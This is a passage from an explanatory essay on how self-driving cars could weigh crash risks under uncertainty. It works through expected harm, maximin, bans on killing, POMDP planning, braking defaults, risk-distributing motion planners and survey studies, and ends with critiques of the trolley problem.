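A rule that minimises expected harm uses the average number of people the car expects. If p is the car's belief that there are two people and 1 − p its belief that there is one, the expected number is 1 + p, and the car swerves when:

0.09 × (1 + p) > 0.15

Swerving is justified only if the expected number of people in the lane is above 1.67, which means p, the probability that there are two, is above about 67%. Swerving when only one person is in the lane adds 0.06 to the expected harm, while braking when there are two adds 0.03. A needless swerve adds twice as much harm, so two people must be more than twice as likely as one before the car swerves.

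The detector's two boxes gave a belief of 0.77, but using the higher error rate lowers it to 0.63, which takes it below the threshold. The table shows this and four other changes to the estimates.

| Estimates | Expected harm of braking | Expected harm of swerving | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% belief in two people | 0.159 | 0.150 | Swerve |
| 63% belief in two people | 0.147 | 0.150 | Brake |
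| 80% two people, 20% nobody | 0.144 | 0.150 | Brake |
| 77% belief, everyone 18 m away | 0.097 | 0.130 | Brake |
| 63% belief, everyone 15 m away | 0.207 | 0.167 | Swerve |
| 77% belief, roadside person tracked more precisely | 0.159 | 0.183 | Brake |

In the third row, the car estimates an 80% chance that two people are in the lane and a 20% chance that the detection is false and the lane is empty. The expected number of people is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is just too low for the car to swerve.

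An error in distance matters more than doubt about whether there is a second person. If the sensor places everyone at 15 metres instead of 16.5, the threshold drops to about 1.3 people, and a 32% probability of two people is enough to make the car swerve. At 18 metres the threshold is about 2.4, so the car brakes even if that probability is 100%.

In the last row, better tracking of the person at the roadside raises her collision probability to 0.73, so the car brakes. The car therefore swerves towards her in the first row only because it tracks her poorly.

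A car that used only the most likely count would swerve under either belief. The choice also depends on how harm is defined. If the car used the chances of death from Monfort and Mueller's formula instead of the chances of serious injury, there would have to be nearly four people in the lane before it swerved.

Most of these reversals add little to the total expected harm. At a belief of 0.77, braking instead of swerving adds 0.009, about one more serious injury in 110 such emergencies. The increase is generally small near a threshold because the options are almost equally good there. Larger measurement errors add more harm. If a car measured 18 metres when everyone was 15 metres away, it would brake at a belief of 0.77, for an expected harm of about 0.23 instead of 0.17. The total also does not show who bears the harm. Raising the belief from 0.63 to 0.77 takes the person at the roadside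 from no risk to a 15% chance of serious injury.

### Maximin and the ban on killing

Maximin chooses the action whose worst-off person fares best. If this is measured by the chance of escaping serious injury instead of the chance of survival, the worst-off person has a 0.91 chance if the car brakes and a 0.85 chance if it swerves, so the car brakes. It would still brake with ten people in the lane, although the expected harm of braking would then be 0.90.

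The counting errors in the table therefore can't change maximin's choice, and in this example the distance errors don't either. The choice still depends on the collision probabilities. If the chance of hitting the person at the roadside fell below 0.36, her risk would be under 0.09 and the car would swerve.

A false positive causes more trouble. Suppose the shape at the roadside is probably a mannequin, with a 5% chance of being a person. If the software calculates the person's risk by assuming she exists, she is still the worst off, so the shape determines the car's path even though it is probably a mannequin. The designer can set a minimum probability for counting a shape as a person. Alternatively, the software can multiply her risk by the probability that she exists, and the car then swerves whenever that probability is below 60%.

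The rule against killing someone who would otherwise live needs a different threshold, the probability at which an action counts as killing. Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a pedestrian hit at the roadside speed about a 2.3% chance of dying, so swerving has a 0.6 × 2.3% ≈ 1.4% chance of killing her. The rule forbids the swerve if the threshold is 1%, but at 5% it permits both options and the robot needs another rule to choose between them.

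If braking in lane counts as doing nothing, errors about the number, distance or existence of people in the lane do not change what this rule permits. An error about the roadside matters only near the limit. With a limit of 1.5%, the rule permits the swerve at a collision probability of 0.6 but forbids it at 0.73, where the chance of killing her is 1.7%.

Philosophers have not settled where such a limit should lie. Kolker and colleagues warn that raising it when an action is expected to bring larger benefits could turn the ban into an elaborate form of utilitarianism, the theory it was meant to oppose. A limit on each decision also does little to restrict the total risk of a manoeuvre. A car that decides ten times a second could take ten successive steps, each with a 0.9% chance of killing someone, and stay below a limit of 1% at every step while the total risk reached nearly 9%.

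### One choice or many

So far the car has chosen once and kept to its choice. Engineers can model the repeated choices of a real drive as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The simpler Markov decision process suits a game like chess, where the player can see the whole board. A POMDP is for an agent that can't see everything, and it consists of:

- states, such as one or two people in the lane
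- actions, such as braking or swerving
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another
- observations, such as two boxes, and how likely each is in each state
- a reward for each outcome, which is negative for harm

The agent never learns the state for certain. It has a belief, which it updates by Bayes' theorem after each observation, as in the calculation that gave 0.77. A policy specifies an action for every belief, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward. For each belief, it takes the action with the highest value of:

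expected reward now + discount × expected value of the next belief

The discount is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The second term lets the agent accept a lower reward now for a better position later. Heather Roff, writing for Brookings in 2018, gives the example of being tired with a paper to finish. A nap is the most attractive action at that moment, but she would get more sleep in total by drinking coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early.

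In the worked example, the car can use the second term to decide whether to look again before acting. Suppose it kept its speed for a tenth of a second to get another image. Even if that image showed exactly how many people there were, braking later would raise the expected harm to about 0.158, compared with 0.150 for swerving immediately, so the information would not be worth the delay.

The car does better if it brakes while it takes a second image. Suppose it brakes straight for a tenth of a second, then swerves if the second image also shows two boxes and keeps braking if it shows one. A swerve at that point would still move the car about 2.2 metres sideways, and the car would reach the roadside at a slightly lower speed, which reduces the risk there from 0.15 to about 0.14. If the detector's errors in the two images are unrelated and the collision probabilities stay the same, the expected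 harm is about 0.13. This is lower than for either of the original options, mostly because of the extra braking. Each further tenth of a second would leave less room to steer.

Roff concludes from models like this that the trolley problem is the wrong way to think about cars. The bystander at the switch makes one choice and knows what will follow, whereas a car makes a sequence of choices, each of which only changes the probabilities of different outcomes. She adds that a learning system would need hundreds or thousands of training episodes to learn how to act in a trolley case, and somebody would have to specify the right answer. Philosophers have not agreed on that answer, so Roff argues that "the math cannot help".

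She also argues that any settled moral theory removes the dilemma. If the car only maximises good outcomes, it saves the larger number, and if it must never kill anyone, the numbers don't matter. But the worked example used a rule of the first kind, and a difference of a metre and a half in distance still changed the choice. A rule against ever killing anyone may permit both options or neither.

Her argument from sequences is right about most of a drive. The best decisions often come several seconds before an emergency, when the car can still slow down. But at the last moment when the car can affect what it hits, there is no later belief to plan for, so the second term drops out and the car takes the action with the best expected reward now. Calculating that reward requires numbers for hitting one person, hitting two, or hitting somebody at a higher speed. Earlier choices depend on the same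 numbers, because the value of slowing down early comes from the outcomes it makes less likely.

A designer who leaves out the ranking still builds one in implicitly. Suppose that every crash with a pedestrian carries the same penalty, regardless of how many people are hit or how badly they are hurt. The car then minimises its chance of hitting anyone, which is 0.9 if it brakes and 0.6 if it swerves, so it swerves even when there is certainly one person in the lane. Swerving raises the expected harm from 0.09 to 0.15, although nobody decided that the increase was acceptable. According to *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, a designer has to decide explicitly or implicitly what an agent should do when all its options are bad.

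Roff accepts much of this. She writes that engineers must trade off conflicting objectives, and that the choice involves values. Her objection is stronger against the idea that ranking outcomes is enough. Solving a POMDP exactly can take too long, so engineers use approximations that aren't guaranteed to find the best action. A car that learns its policy from experience may also have had almost no practice with rare crashes. In an unfamiliar situation, its policy could lead to the worse of two outcomes even if its reward function ranks them correctly.

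### Judging a decision by how it might end

Expected harm combines all possible outcomes into one number. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson doubts that outcomes can always be compared on a single scale, and he proposed hypothetical retrospection instead. This procedure judges a choice as it would look in hindsight after each possible outcome. A program using it chose a coin toss for a holiday over a guaranteed apple.

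In that program, Kolker and colleagues turned the procedure into a series of attacks. One branch attacks a branch of another action if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did the other branch violate a moral principle that this one did not?
2. Was the other action more likely to violate that principle?

Because of the second question, bad luck alone does not count against a decision. The program selects an action with no attacked branches if there is one. Otherwise, it selects the action whose attacked branches have the lowest total probability.

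The 2023 version handled single decisions. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extended it to sequences of decisions, using an old dilemma about stealing medicine. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin, and the next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour. If he takes his neighbour Carla's insulin without permission, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die.

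This example compares only two plans, waiting for both hours and stealing at once. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected value of −5. Waiting leaves Hal alive with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so it has an expected value of −8.4. If saving lives is the only principle, the branches in which Hal waits and dies, with a total probability of 0.84, are open to attack because stealing had better prospects and could have turned out better. No branch in which Hal steals is open to attack, even the one where both people die, so the procedure recommends stealing.

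Adding an absolute rule against stealing, with the same priority as saving lives, changes the recommendation. Every branch of stealing breaks the rule and no branch of waiting does, so the attacked probability is 1 for stealing but still 0.84 for waiting, and Hal should wait. If the people responsible for the system rank saving lives above the ban, that principle blocks the ban's attacks, and the procedure recommends stealing again.

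If a car only minimises expected harm, the procedure explains its choice but doesn't change it. The car can always answer the second question by showing that its action had the lower expected harm, even if the outcome was bad. At a belief of 0.77, for example, it could defend a swerve that injured the person at the roadside because braking had the higher expected harm. The procedure can change the choice if a designer adds another principle, such as a ban on harming people who were safe.

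The programs also let a designer treat some values as immeasurably greater than others, so that no number of broken legs outweighs a death. But the 2023 program gives the greater value priority however small the probability that it is at stake. On the road, a one-in-a-million chance of a death would outweigh the near certainty of several serious injuries.

Speed is another obstacle. On an ordinary laptop, the 2025 planner took 52 to 77 milliseconds to solve versions of the insulin case with ten-minute steps. Kolker and colleagues designed it to plan in advance, and a planner for a car would have to consider far more states.

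### Slam on the brakes

Many engineers would skip all of these calculations. In 2016, Andrew Chatham, an engineer at X, a sister company of Google, said that the answer to such dilemmas "is almost always 'slam on the brakes'", except in "a pretty extreme situation". Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* reports his reasons. The car's estimates are more certain for what is directly in front of it, and it controls its motion more precisely when braking than when swerving. He added that the company's cars had never faced such a dilemma, and that facing one would usually mean the car had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier.

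Chatham's point about confidence conflicts with the rule that minimises expected harm. Under that rule, the car swerved partly because it had so little information about the roadside. Chatham treats the same lack of information as a reason to stay in the lane. He seems right, because the car's sensors have covered that area less thoroughly than the lane, and its error estimates for the roadside are probably less reliable too.

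The philosopher Rebecca Davnall gives the fullest defence of braking in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019). She argues that a car facing an unavoidable collision should always brake in a straight line if no other vehicle is involved. A swerving car hits at a higher speed and is more likely to skid, and a skidding car can spin and hit something side-on, without the protection of its crumple zone. According to figures she quotes, crashes at 30 mph kill 3% of drivers in frontal impacts and 25% in impacts on the driver's side.

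The worked example leaves out skidding, and a small chance of it would change the result. If two people are certainly in the lane, swerving is better by 0.03. If a skid added 0.3 to the expected harm, a 10% chance of skidding would cancel that advantage. At a belief of 0.77 that the two people are there, the advantage is smaller, and a 3% chance of skidding would cancel it.

Davnall also considers whether a large enough group in the lane could justify a swerve. She replies that cameras can't see people standing behind those at the front, that one frail person may be hurt worse than several sturdy ones, and that children in the road may leap back onto the pavement just as the car arrives there. These are good reasons to distrust a comparison of two people with one, but they are weaker for a comparison of ten with one, because hidden or frail people may be in the lane as well as at the roadside.

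Another advantage of braking is that other road users expect it. People also seem to prefer it as a default. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies with 1,638 participants, covering cases with known and unknown probabilities, and its subtitle describes the finding as a preference for defaults. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of the debate, reports that survey participants want the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop even when this does not produce the best outcome.

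The case against only braking, the default, is clearest when there is empty space beside the obstacle. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the "last point" for steering, the shortest distance at which a car at a given speed can still steer around something. With the grip and reaction time of the worked example, a car at 15 m/s needs about 15 metres to move 2 metres sideways and 19.5 metres to stop. At 30 m/s, it needs about 32 metres to move aside and 69 to stop. If a person is between those two distances from the car, a car that only brakes will hit someone it could have steered around, and this range widens with speed.

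*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) summarises an older review of track tests, simulator studies and accident records involving human drivers. The older review found that steering, with or without braking, avoided obstacles better than braking alone, but that drivers were reluctant to steer. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) reports that braking is still the most common response.

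A car can control a planned swerve. In vehicle tests, van der Ploeg and colleagues completed an evasive manoeuvre by steering alone, by braking the wheels on one side harder than those on the other, and by combining the two. These tests don't show that a car can do the same on a crowded street with an unknown surface.

Davnall limits her conclusion to a single vehicle because other traffic creates harder cases. If a truck is coming head-on, stopping does little to soften the crash, and mounting a low kerb may be safer. If a tarpaulin blows across the road while a truck follows close behind, the car should brake gently and drive over it, but only if the car can be sure the object is a tarpaulin. On a bend, a car that uses all its grip for braking may run straight on into the oncoming lane. She thinks bends are a smaller problem because cars should already be driving more slowly there.

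Where no space is free, the rule of braking in lane requires no count, ages or injury curve, so the errors in the table don't affect it. At a belief of 0.77, it adds only 0.009 to expected harm. With five people in the lane, it adds 0.30 (0.45 against 0.15), which is much harder to justify.

A designer could define Chatham's "extreme situation" numerically by allowing a swerve only if it at least halves the expected harm. The car in the example would then swerve only if its lane held at least 3.3 people, a threshold that ranges from 2.6 to 4.7 with the distance errors. At all three distances, it would brake for the pair and swerve for a group of five. An error of 1.5 metres could change the choice only for a group of three or four.

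## Motion planners that divide risk among road users

A rule for when to swerve matters only in the last second before a crash, but a car affects other people's risks on every drive. If it passes between a cyclist and a truck, moving half a metre towards the truck makes the cyclist safer and the car's own passengers less safe. The software that chooses a car's trajectory is called a motion planner, and any planner divides risk in this way, at least implicitly. Geisslinger and colleagues, whose equations estimate harm from mass and speed, built a planner that divides it explicitly. Their paper appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in February 2023.

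### From many trajectories to one

The planner repeats four steps for as long as the car is driving:

1. It generates many possible trajectories from the car's current position and speed, and calculates every road user's risk under each one.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best level that isn't empty.
4. It selects the trajectory with the lowest cost, follows it for one time step and starts again.

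A person's risk changes along a trajectory as the car approaches and passes them. If the risk to a cyclist is 0.02, then 0.05, then 0.03 at successive moments, the planner uses the maximum, 0.05. Adding the three would count the same possible collision more than once.

The validity levels, from worst to best, are:

- trajectories the car cannot physically follow
- trajectories with a collision on the planned path
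- trajectories that exceed the maximum acceptable risk
- valid trajectories

Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the maximum acceptable risk with a car behind a cyclist. Overtaking would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, so the planner stays behind, however much time overtaking could save. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner chooses from the next level down, whereas a ban on killing can leave a car with no permitted action. For the car itself, the planner combines the risks of separate collisions before comparing the result with the limit, so two risks of 0.1 count as 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

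Geisslinger and colleagues do not specify what the limit should be, but suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication. They expect the public to demand much greater safety from an automated car.

### The cost of a trajectory

For a valid trajectory, the cost combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. In the lower levels, only risk counts. The formula for the risk cost is:

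risk cost = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

Each w is a weight that somebody has to choose. The four J terms are:

- J_B, the average risk of all road users
- J_E, the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs
- J_M, the greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1
- J_R, a discount on the risks of people who are responsible for the danger

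J_M is a version of maximin that ignores probability, so a collision with a harm of 0.25 counts the same whether it is likely or very unlikely. Geisslinger and colleagues introduced γ to reduce the term. Because harm is at most 1, a higher γ makes the term smaller.

Suppose that in the worked example two people are certainly in the lane. Both options lead to a collision on the planned path, so the planner considers only risk. The table leaves out responsibility and the car's passengers, whose risk from hitting a pedestrian is close to zero.

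| Term | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Average difference | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Greatest harm, with γ = 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The planner brakes, although swerving has the lower expected harm. With these settings it would brake no matter how many people were in the lane, but with γ = 2 it would swerve if there were nine or more.

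Detecting more people who are not at risk under either option can also change the planner's choice. Geisslinger and colleagues use averages so that the terms keep a similar size on busy and empty streets. But if the car also detects 30 such people on a distant pavement, the averages shrink while the greatest harm stays the same. With γ = 2 and nine people in the lane, the planner would then go back to braking.

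### Discounting the risks of responsible people

The responsibility term gives each road user a number r from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and subtracts that share of their risk from the cost. If r could reach 1, the planner would ignore the person completely. Geisslinger and colleagues describe three grounds for responsibility:

- Breaking traffic rules. The software works out the area a road user could legally reach. If a collision would happen outside this area, that road user is responsible for it.
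- Bringing danger into traffic. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a small responsibility, which depends on the vehicle's mass.
- Having had other options. In a rear-end collision, the vehicle behind is responsible.

One purpose of the term is to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars knowing the cars will stop. But Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the software cannot distinguish such a pedestrian from someone running for her life. The woman the Uber car killed in Tempe was crossing outside a crosswalk, so her risk would probably have counted for less too.

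The formula in the 2022 preprint also has a problem, because it gives J_R as a sum but J_B as an average. With ten road users, J_B includes a tenth of each person's risk. If one of them had an r of 0.2, J_R as a sum would subtract a fifth of her risk, and the planner would lower its cost by endangering her. J_R must also be an average for the discount to work as the paper describes.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

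Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded from real traffic and others constructed to be dangerous. They gave equal weight to the three principles they tested and left out responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

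Most risks were close to zero under every planner, so the comparison focuses on the 100 highest for each group of road users. Risk was lower for everyone when the planner took it into account. The ethical planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish one did, but significantly lowered the risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary by the university institute that funded the work, also emphasises the higher risk that a selfish planner imposes on cyclists.

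The simulated accidents support this less clearly. When Geisslinger and colleagues added up the harm from collisions that occurred in the simulations, the totals for other road users were similar under the ethical and selfish planners. They attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The ethical planner therefore reduced the risk it calculated more than it reduced the resulting harm, though with so few accidents the difference may be due to chance.

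The planner's risk calculation accounts for uncertainty about where road users will move, but not about whether the car has detected them. It therefore omits a missed pedestrian from every term and counts a false detection in full towards J_M, much as can happen under maximin.

Misclassification could also distort the result. If the planner's software had classified the woman in Tempe as a vehicle, as Uber's did part of the time, it would have used the harm curve for people inside vehicles.

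### Principles that conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, a two-page comment in the same journal. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the debate as two objections: that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles can directly conflict in some scenarios.

The complaint about context applies to maximin, which Rawls used to choose the basic rules of a society that people would have to live under for their whole lives. Anyone who uses the same principle to decide how a car passes a cyclist needs a further argument for doing so, and for ignoring how likely the cyclist is to be hurt.

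The principles can conflict. In the worked example, average risk favours swerving while the other two terms favour braking. A designer might accept that, since the weights exist to settle such conflicts. It is harder to accept that the equality term can lead the planner to raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose that one trajectory gives two people risks of 0.1 and 0.3, another gives both a risk of 0.3, and the greatest harm is the same in both cases. With equal weights, the average and the difference add up to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for the first trajectory and 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 for the second. The planner therefore chooses the second, which HERA's Pareto principle would forbid.

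Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer can avoid it here by giving equality no more than half the weight of average risk, because raising the lowest risk then never reduces the total cost. But the simulations used equal weights.

In partial defence, Geisslinger and colleagues argue in the original paper that no single principle is enough to divide risk fairly, and they cite the European Commission's expert group in support. They present their weights as an example and want the real ones to come from a social consensus, with user studies as the next step. Different countries, or even individual users, might choose different weights.

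Kirchmair and Paulo's own proposal has a similar difficulty. In *Enter Technico*, a review of their later book on self-driving cars, Hölzer (2025) says they hold that a policy has more support the more it reflects public preferences and the better it fits moral theories. Hölzer objects that they leave the balance between the two largely unspecified, so their approach needs weights as well.

### Risk from another driver's perspective

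Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different objection, that the planner calculates every risk from the automated car's perspective. Suppose the car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and moves in front of it. The planner has the car's exact intended path, so it may rate the manoeuvre as safe even though the other driver has had no chance to see the car coming. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. That seems mistaken, because the planner's harm equations assign greater harm to a lighter or unprotected road user.

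Their own planner, which they published in 2026, calculates the risk of each possible collision twice. One calculation uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the other uses that road user's uncertainty about the car. The planner can then minimise any of three costs, alongside following its route:

- egoistic: the risk from the car's perspective
- altruistic: the risk from the other road users' perspectives
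- collective: the average of the two

They simulated 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions and the rest on highways or where vehicles merge. Since models of what other drivers expect an automated car to do are still rudimentary, they set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. The egoistic planner ignores this setting, so it ran only once per scenario, and each scenario needed seven runs in total.

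The perspective changed how the car drove. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic planner turned left before an approaching vehicle arrived, while the other two stopped and let it pass. In a merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low. When that uncertainty was moderate or high, the car slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back.

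The collective planner reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic planner, and increased the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The car was barely slower at the T-junctions, covering about 52 metres on average with either planner. The altruistic planner did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk but did not consistently make other people much safer than the collective planner did, and at high uncertainty the car covered only 46 metres.

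These percentages describe the total risk the planner calculates for the next few seconds, so an 8% reduction does not mean 8% fewer injuries. A real driver might brake or swerve in surprise when a car appears from the blind spot, but the simulated drivers did not react to the car, so surprise never caused a crash. Part of the reduction therefore measures how much less uncertain the other drivers would be about the car, and it is unclear how many collisions that would prevent. Nobody measured the low, moderate and high settings on real drivers, which adds to the doubt.

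### Learning to limit risk

The planners described so far use a formula to compare trajectories while the car is driving. Li and Okhrin use the formula during training instead. Their system, EthicAR, learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in simulated traffic. A neural network repeatedly chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a time for reaching them, and ordinary control software carries out the choice.

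During training, the network earns rewards for making progress and arriving safely. It also incurs a cost that combines average risk, inequality and greatest harm, using Geisslinger and colleagues' formulas without the responsibility term. The network has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the accumulated cost below a limit. To enforce this, the training maximises:

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

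The training software increases λ while the cost is above the limit, which penalizes risky driving more heavily. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the software also replays them to the network more often than uneventful ones.

Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, which was recorded in six US cities, and tested it on 75 other scenarios. The table gives average risks at the strictest of three cost limits. The standard planner has no risk cost, and the "penalty" planner subtracts the risk cost from the reward without setting a limit.

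| Planner | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Penalty, everyone's risk | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| EthicAR without memory of earlier moments | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| EthicAR without extra replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| EthicAR, car's own risk only | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Most of the reduction in other road users' risk came from minimising the car's own risk. A version of EthicAR that did only this reduced their risk from 0.398 to 0.099, because avoiding a collision protects both road users. Counting everyone's risk lowered it further, to 0.071, but the results varied so much between scenarios (a standard deviation of about 0.07) that this further reduction is uncertain. Li and Okhrin also emphasise that counting everyone's risk made the car itself safer. It did at the two stricter limits, but at the loosest one the car's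 risk was 0.031, compared with 0.025 when EthicAR minimised only that risk.

In one test, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with congested oncoming traffic. The standard planner and the versions without memory or extra replay tried to overtake through a small gap, while EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist.

The rewards also involve moral choices. They deduct 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for leaving the road. Under the rewards alone, running off an empty road is as bad as running someone over. The separate risk cost pushes the network away from hitting people, but how far depends on the limit the designer chooses.

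The network also had better information than a real car would. Li and Okhrin assumed reliable perception, and they calculated the risks to pedestrians and cyclists during training from the paths those people actually took in the recordings, with random noise added, instead of from predicted paths.

The results for all three planners come from simulations. According to a press release on Presseportal, the Technical University of Munich planned to test Geisslinger and colleagues' planner on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR. A road test would include missed detections and people who react to the car, both of which the simulations leave out.

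### Where people would put the car

If the weights are to come from a social consensus, researchers need to find out how people want to divide risk. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed a representative sample of people in Germany. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. Moving the car closer to one road user raised the chance of hitting that one, and the middle position had the lowest overall chance of an accident. The car could hit only one of the two, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

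Of the 4,104 people who began the survey, 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly, and the results cover only them. When the other two cars carried one passenger each, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers differed, they placed it closer to the car with fewer passengers, accepting a higher chance of an accident in return for fewer deaths if one happened. Krügel and Uhl estimate that increasing the passengers in one car from one to five, while the other still carried one, moved the self-driving car by about 9 of the 99 steps. Participants moved it less when the fuller car was on the right, possibly because German drivers learn to leave a gap beside the leftmost lane for emergency vehicles.

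A shift of only 9 steps may be enough to minimise expected deaths. Suppose each step towards a car multiplies the chance of hitting it by 1.1 and divides the chance of hitting the other car by 1.1. With five people on one side and one on the other, expected deaths are lowest about 8 steps from the middle, towards the one person. Beyond that, the extra danger to the one person outweighs the benefit to the five.

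Cyclists received slightly more room than a car with one passenger. Their vulnerability can't easily explain this, since every collision was fatal. Krügel and Uhl suggest that this could be justified because cyclists impose less risk on others, which is also one of the grounds Geisslinger and colleagues use in their responsibility term.

Participants placed the car in much the same position when they imagined riding in it, even though leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. Bonnefon and colleagues had found a social dilemma in which people approve of self-sacrificing cars but would rather buy protective ones. Krügel and Uhl conclude that this dilemma may be weaker when the choice is about risk instead of certain death. However, they asked where the car should drive, while the earlier gap appeared only when people said what they would buy. A proper comparison would require asking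 people whether they would buy a car that drives closer to the emptier vehicle.

Sources disagree about how much people think the number of lives at risk should matter when they can choose to treat both sides equally. Hölzer reports that Kirchmair and Paulo's book cites Bigman and Gray as finding that 81.6% of people would still save as many lives as possible. By his reading of the supplementary data, 81.6% chose equal treatment and only 17.9% preferred to save more lives. Krügel and Uhl's participants could treat both sides equally by leaving the car in the middle, but on average they moved it slightly towards the car with fewer people in it.

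## Whether the dilemma is a good test

In Krügel and Uhl's study, participants could move their car in 99 small steps, each with its own chances of an accident, whereas the bystander at the trolley switch has two options and knows how both will end. Several philosophers and engineers think this difference makes the dilemma useless for cars, or even harmful because the dilemma distracts from better questions. The dilemma's defenders reply that nobody should expect a thought experiment to work as an engineering tool.

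### Two options and certain outcomes

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, lists the usual objections to trolley problems. They present a false choice between two actions, assume that outcomes are certain and that the car has complete information about its surroundings, and describe an improbable situation. A trolley case also excludes compromises that a real tunnel might allow, such as swerving as far as possible without touching the wall, so that the child could survive by moving just enough.

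Goodall, a transport researcher, describes a car that has to decide whether to change lanes. It estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 2% chance that a vehicle is in its blind spot. The chance that someone runs out is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. If the car would certainly hit her by staying in its lane, and would certainly hit any vehicle in the blind spot by changing lanes, then changing lanes is better unless hitting the vehicle is more than about 31 times as bad as hitting the pedestrian. Somebody has to make a moral judgment about that ratio, but the car has to estimate the probabilities.

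In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) recalls making a similar objection with Jilles Smids in 2016. They argued that choosing between known outcomes is a different task from choosing between risks, and that trolley cases leave out responsibility. When philosophy teachers present the footbridge case, a student often asks whether the person who pushes the man would go to jail. The teacher tells the student to set that question aside, which nobody can do after a real crash.

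Keeling (2019) replies in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that an unrealistic case can still isolate a principle. No real gas is an ideal gas, yet the ideal gas law describes fairly well how the pressure of many real gases changes with temperature. Philosophers similarly simplify cases to find out which features make an action right or wrong.

In Keeling's own example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake, letting him slide into the pedestrians and kill them, or accelerate into him, killing him but deflecting the skid. Keeling thinks braking is permissible. If he is right, minimising harm can't be all that matters, and we can draw that conclusion without sensor data. He directs the example against Julian De Freitas and two co-authors, who wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm, but the word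 "main" leaves room for other goals.

The comparison with physics has a weakness. Physicists can measure real gases and find where the law fails, for example at very high pressure. There is no similar way to measure how far a moral verdict holds outside the case it came from, so applying the verdict to a real street requires a further argument.

On risk, Keeling separates two parts of a decision:

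value of an action = sum over possible situations of (belief in the situation × moral value of the outcome)

He argues that trolley cases help only with moral value, which a designer has to settle whether or not the outcomes are certain. This works well for a rule that adds up harm, but less well for a ban. Suppose people judge that nobody may kill one person to save five. A designer can get this result from the formula only by counting a killing as more than five times as bad as letting someone die, say six times. The car would then not impose a 1% chance of killing one person even to spare someone else a 5% chance of dying, since 6 × 1% is more than 5%. Some people who accept the ban would reject the car's choice, and a case with certain outcomes cannot show whether they are right.

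Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest including the uncertainty in the case. The switch might have only an 80% chance of working, or the bystander might face a stated legal penalty. Throwing the unreliable switch would result in 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 expected deaths, compared with 5 for doing nothing. Researchers could use such cases to study how people weigh risk, but readers are still told the probability and don't have to estimate it.

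Responsibility may be easier to add. Nyholm reports that the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm think someone who caused a dangerous situation may be more liable to bear the harm, whereas the people in the standard trolley cases are equally innocent. But Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White find a useful distinction between involved and uninvolved people in Foot's and Thomson's early papers, and the German Ethics Commission's rules use the same distinction.

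### A situation that should never arise

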